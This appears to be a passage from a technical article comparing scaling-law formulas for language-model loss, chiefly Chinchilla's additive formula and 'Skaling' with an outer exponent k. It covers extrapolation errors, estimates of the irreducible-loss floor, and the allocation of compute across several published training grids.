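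The constants for their own grid show what this means in practice. Going from 5 to 50 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.3 nats for a model with 200 million parameters and 0.5 nats for one with 2 billion. Chinchilla's formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 0.36 nats for both. (These are our calculations from rounded constants.)

To test the law, they held back the largest models, the longest runs, and a few runs that exceeded the rest in both model size and length. Each cell below gives the average error as a percentage of the loss, first for Chinchilla's formula and then for Skaling.

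| Training runs | Fitted k | Larger models | More data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.41 | 1.48 → 0.47 | 1.98 → 0.88 | 2.46 → 2.31 |
| Meta's own grid | 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.39 | 1.44 → 0.58 | 5.17 → 0.70 |
| Farseer, program code | 0.77 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.26 | – |
| Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.16 → 1.28 | 0.63 → 0.51 | – |

The largest improvement, from 5.17% to 0.70%, depends on only three runs. The errors across the Farseer grid are broader evidence. Chinchilla's formula is accurate in the middle of the grid but errs in opposite directions at neighbouring corners, where models are trained on very little or very much data for their size. Leaving out an interaction would produce this pattern.

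In another test, closer to how laboratories use scaling laws, Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter and held back the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups. Skaling predicted these runs with an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for Chinchilla's formula. Even fitting a separate power law to each group, which cannot be used to choose an allocation, gave an error of 0.99%.

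On program code the coupling is weaker, and k rises to 0.90 if the fit uses only the lower-compute runs. Skaling still predicts longer runs better, but the absolute gains are small. On Chinchilla's data, its predictions are slightly worse for larger models and slightly better for more data, and both differences are small enough to be noise.

Model size and data may still have interacted in Chinchilla's models. Poor tuning could have hidden the interaction, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not adjust their settings as closely to each run. The fit also used all 245 recovered points, including the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main replication. Those outliers are models trained on very little data for their size, where an interaction should be easiest to see.

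### How much of the error comes from the floor

Some of Chinchilla's poor extrapolation comes from a badly estimated floor rather than from the missing interaction. Videau and colleagues tested this by fitting the difference in loss between paired runs, which cancels the floor. In each pair, one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. They then estimated the floor from the loss that the other terms left unexplained.

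For the seven Farseer runs furthest outside the grid, the new fit cut the error of Chinchilla's additive formula from 2.46% to 0.79% and Skaling's from 2.32% to 1.55%, which made Chinchilla's formula the more accurate of the two. On Meta's own grid, however, the new fit lowered Chinchilla's error only from 5.17% to 3.67%, while Skaling's fell from 0.70% to 0.41%.

An additive law can therefore predict a distant run well if its floor happens to be right, so the improvement from adding k doesn't measure the interaction alone. This doesn't restore the case for additivity, because the new fit raised Chinchilla's error for longer Farseer runs from 1.98% to 2.61%.

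### Tests by other groups

Busbridge and colleagues used the same formula a year and a half earlier to predict the loss of ordinary models before studying distillation. Their fit to 73 runs gave an outer exponent k of 0.452, with a 90% interval of 0.442 to 0.461. This is close to the Farseer value, although they used different text and a different method of setting learning rates. They say that leaving all the exponents free gave a significantly better fit and better extrapolation than fixing k at 1, as in Chinchilla's formula, or β at 1, as in Kaplan's. They give no figures for this.

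The clearest independent test comes from OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and data, they tried several learning rates and batch sizes and kept the lowest loss, which makes it less likely that poorly tuned settings created the interaction.

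They fitted both formulas without the largest model and then predicted its losses. The typical error was 0.0174 nats with Chinchilla's formula and 0.0056 with Skaling, and k was 0.41. As the amount of data increased, the errors of Chinchilla's additive formula also changed in opposite directions for small and large models, as they would if the formula left out an interaction between model size and data. The test extrapolates only a short way, since the largest model is less than twice the size of the second largest.

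Li and colleagues, who created Farseer, report that its nine-constant law also extrapolates well. Its average error was 0.50% on runs outside their grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's formula. Videau and colleagues got much worse results from the same law and conclude that Skaling is more accurate and has fewer constants.

That comparison may reflect the fitting methods more than the laws themselves. Li and colleagues estimate their nine constants in stages, from differences between neighbouring runs. When they fitted all nine at once, the errors were about ten times larger, even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points. Videau and colleagues mostly fitted all nine at once. They also tried the staged method, but holding back runs for testing left gaps in the sequences it needs. Skaling is easier to fit, which is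 an advantage, but the comparison does not show that it describes the loss better.

*Practical Scaling Laws* proposes a formula that couples model size and data in a different way. The reducible loss is proportional to h/(1 + h), where h is the sum of terms for limited size, limited training and overfitting. This keeps the loss below that of a model that has learned nothing, and makes the mixed derivative negative wherever a larger model still helps. Compared with other formulas, including Chinchilla's and Farseer's, it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, among them all of those on five published sets of language models.

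Those results are evidence against the plain sum, but they do not show that an outer exponent is better than other kinds of coupling, because the tests did not include Skaling. The overfitting term may also account for some of the improvement. Barkeshli and colleagues' neural network predicted Chinchilla's losses better than the formula did, but this does not show what the formula gets wrong.

### Why a fitted floor near zero proves little

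Adding the outer exponent k lowers the fitted irreducible loss in all of these comparisons, and the table shows how the other exponents change. With k included, the reducible loss falls as N^(−αk) when data is unlimited and as D^(−βk) when model size is unlimited, so αk and βk are the values to compare with Chinchilla's α and β.

| Training runs | Floor, additive | Floor, with k | Exponents for size and data, additive | Exponents for size and data, with k |
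|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Meta's own grid | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.20 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.14 |

(The products are our arithmetic. Floors in different rows are not comparable, because the studies used different text and measures of loss.)

In each row, the formula with k has less irreducible loss, but the rest of the loss shrinks more slowly. These two differences nearly cancel over the range of the experiments. For example, suppose two formulas both predict a loss of 2 nats at some level of compute. One has no irreducible loss and an exponent of 0.05, while the other has an irreducible loss of 1 nat and an exponent of 0.10 for the rest. Their predictions differ by at most 0.7% between a tenth of that compute and ten times as much. At ten million times the original compute, the first predicts 0.89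 nats and the second 1.20.

The interaction gives some independent information about k, so a large grid constrains the floor better than a single curve does. But none of the runs comes close to the point where the loss stops falling, and Videau and colleagues do not take their floor of 0.03 as evidence that the true floor is zero. The trade-off between k and the floor may also explain why Busbridge and colleagues' floor is only 1.22 nats, lower than Chinchilla's. They suspected their method of setting learning rates, but their formula also has an outer exponent below 1.

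Luo and colleagues, who studied program code, went further and suggest that scaling may have no performance ceiling. Farseer's law fitted their 117 runs slightly better than Chinchilla's, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and its floor was zero instead of 0.22. However, the small gain in accuracy comes from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Their fitted law predicts that the loss with unlimited data falls from about 0.18 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters to 0.014 for one with a trillion, but no run in the study comes close to testing that prediction.

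### What the interaction does to allocation

Adding k affects the best split between parameters and data only by changing the fitted values of the inner exponents, α and β. The best number of tokens per parameter scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it rises with compute if α is larger than β and falls if α is smaller.

| Training runs | Growth in tokens per parameter, additive | Growth in tokens per parameter, with k |
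|---|---|---|
| Farseer | C^0.03 | C^−0.11 |
| Busbridge and colleagues | – | C^−0.03 |
| Meta's own grid | C^0.05 | C^0.07 |
| OpenEuroLLM | C^0.05 | C^0.17 |

(The last three rows are our arithmetic from the published exponents.)

With a hundred times as much compute, the formula with k cuts the best ratio by about 40% on Farseer, raises it by about 40% on Meta's grid and more than doubles it for OpenEuroLLM. Coupling alone therefore favours neither larger models nor more data.

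Videau and colleagues checked the Farseer trend without using either formula. They smoothed the measured losses in two ways and found the points where a 1% increase in model size lowered the loss as much as a 1% increase in data. The best ratio fell with compute as C^−0.14 under one method and C^−0.15 under the other, which supports Skaling's result for those runs.

Li and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. In their law, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and they note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 were also trained on many tokens per parameter. This is weak support, because developers also train small models for longer to save on running costs. The two smoothed estimates are more direct evidence for the range of the experiments, but they don't establish what happens beyond it.

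Farseer and Meta's grid may differ partly because the two groups count parameters differently. Farseer's N leaves out embeddings, while the model dimensions in Meta's grid imply that its counts include them. Leaving out embeddings reduces the count of Farseer's smallest model from 335 million to 201 million but barely changes the count of its largest. As in Kaplan's study, this makes the best model size appear to grow faster and the best number of tokens per parameter appear to fall. Refitting the Farseer runs with a full count of compute would show how much of the fall remains.

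Li and colleagues left out embeddings because doing so made their prediction for the 25.1-billion-parameter model more than four times as accurate. Busbridge and colleagues also got the cleanest fit by counting parameters without embeddings, but they included the last layer and attention when calculating compute. Their allocation exponent for model size was 0.513, almost the same as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, despite the outer exponent in their formula.

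### Inside or outside the bracket

These results support the coupling in Droppo and Elibol's formula but not its placement of the floor inside the bracket, because all the large tests of an outer exponent put the floor outside it. Kricheli and colleagues fitted Droppo and Elibol's formula to language models, but only to models with 5 to 77 million parameters, and they aimed to compare choices of training runs rather than positions of the floor.

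The Farseer runs are poorly suited to telling the two formulas apart, because Skaling's fitted floor is almost zero there and the formulas are identical when there is no floor. Meta's grid is more promising. If k is 0.31 and the floor is 1.14 nats, the floor term inside Droppo and Elibol's bracket is about 9% of the total at a loss of 2.4 nats. Their formula would then behave almost as if it had no floor over most of the grid, while Skaling's curve would already be levelling off. Fitting both formulas to Meta's runs and comparing their predictions for the largest models would test this directly.
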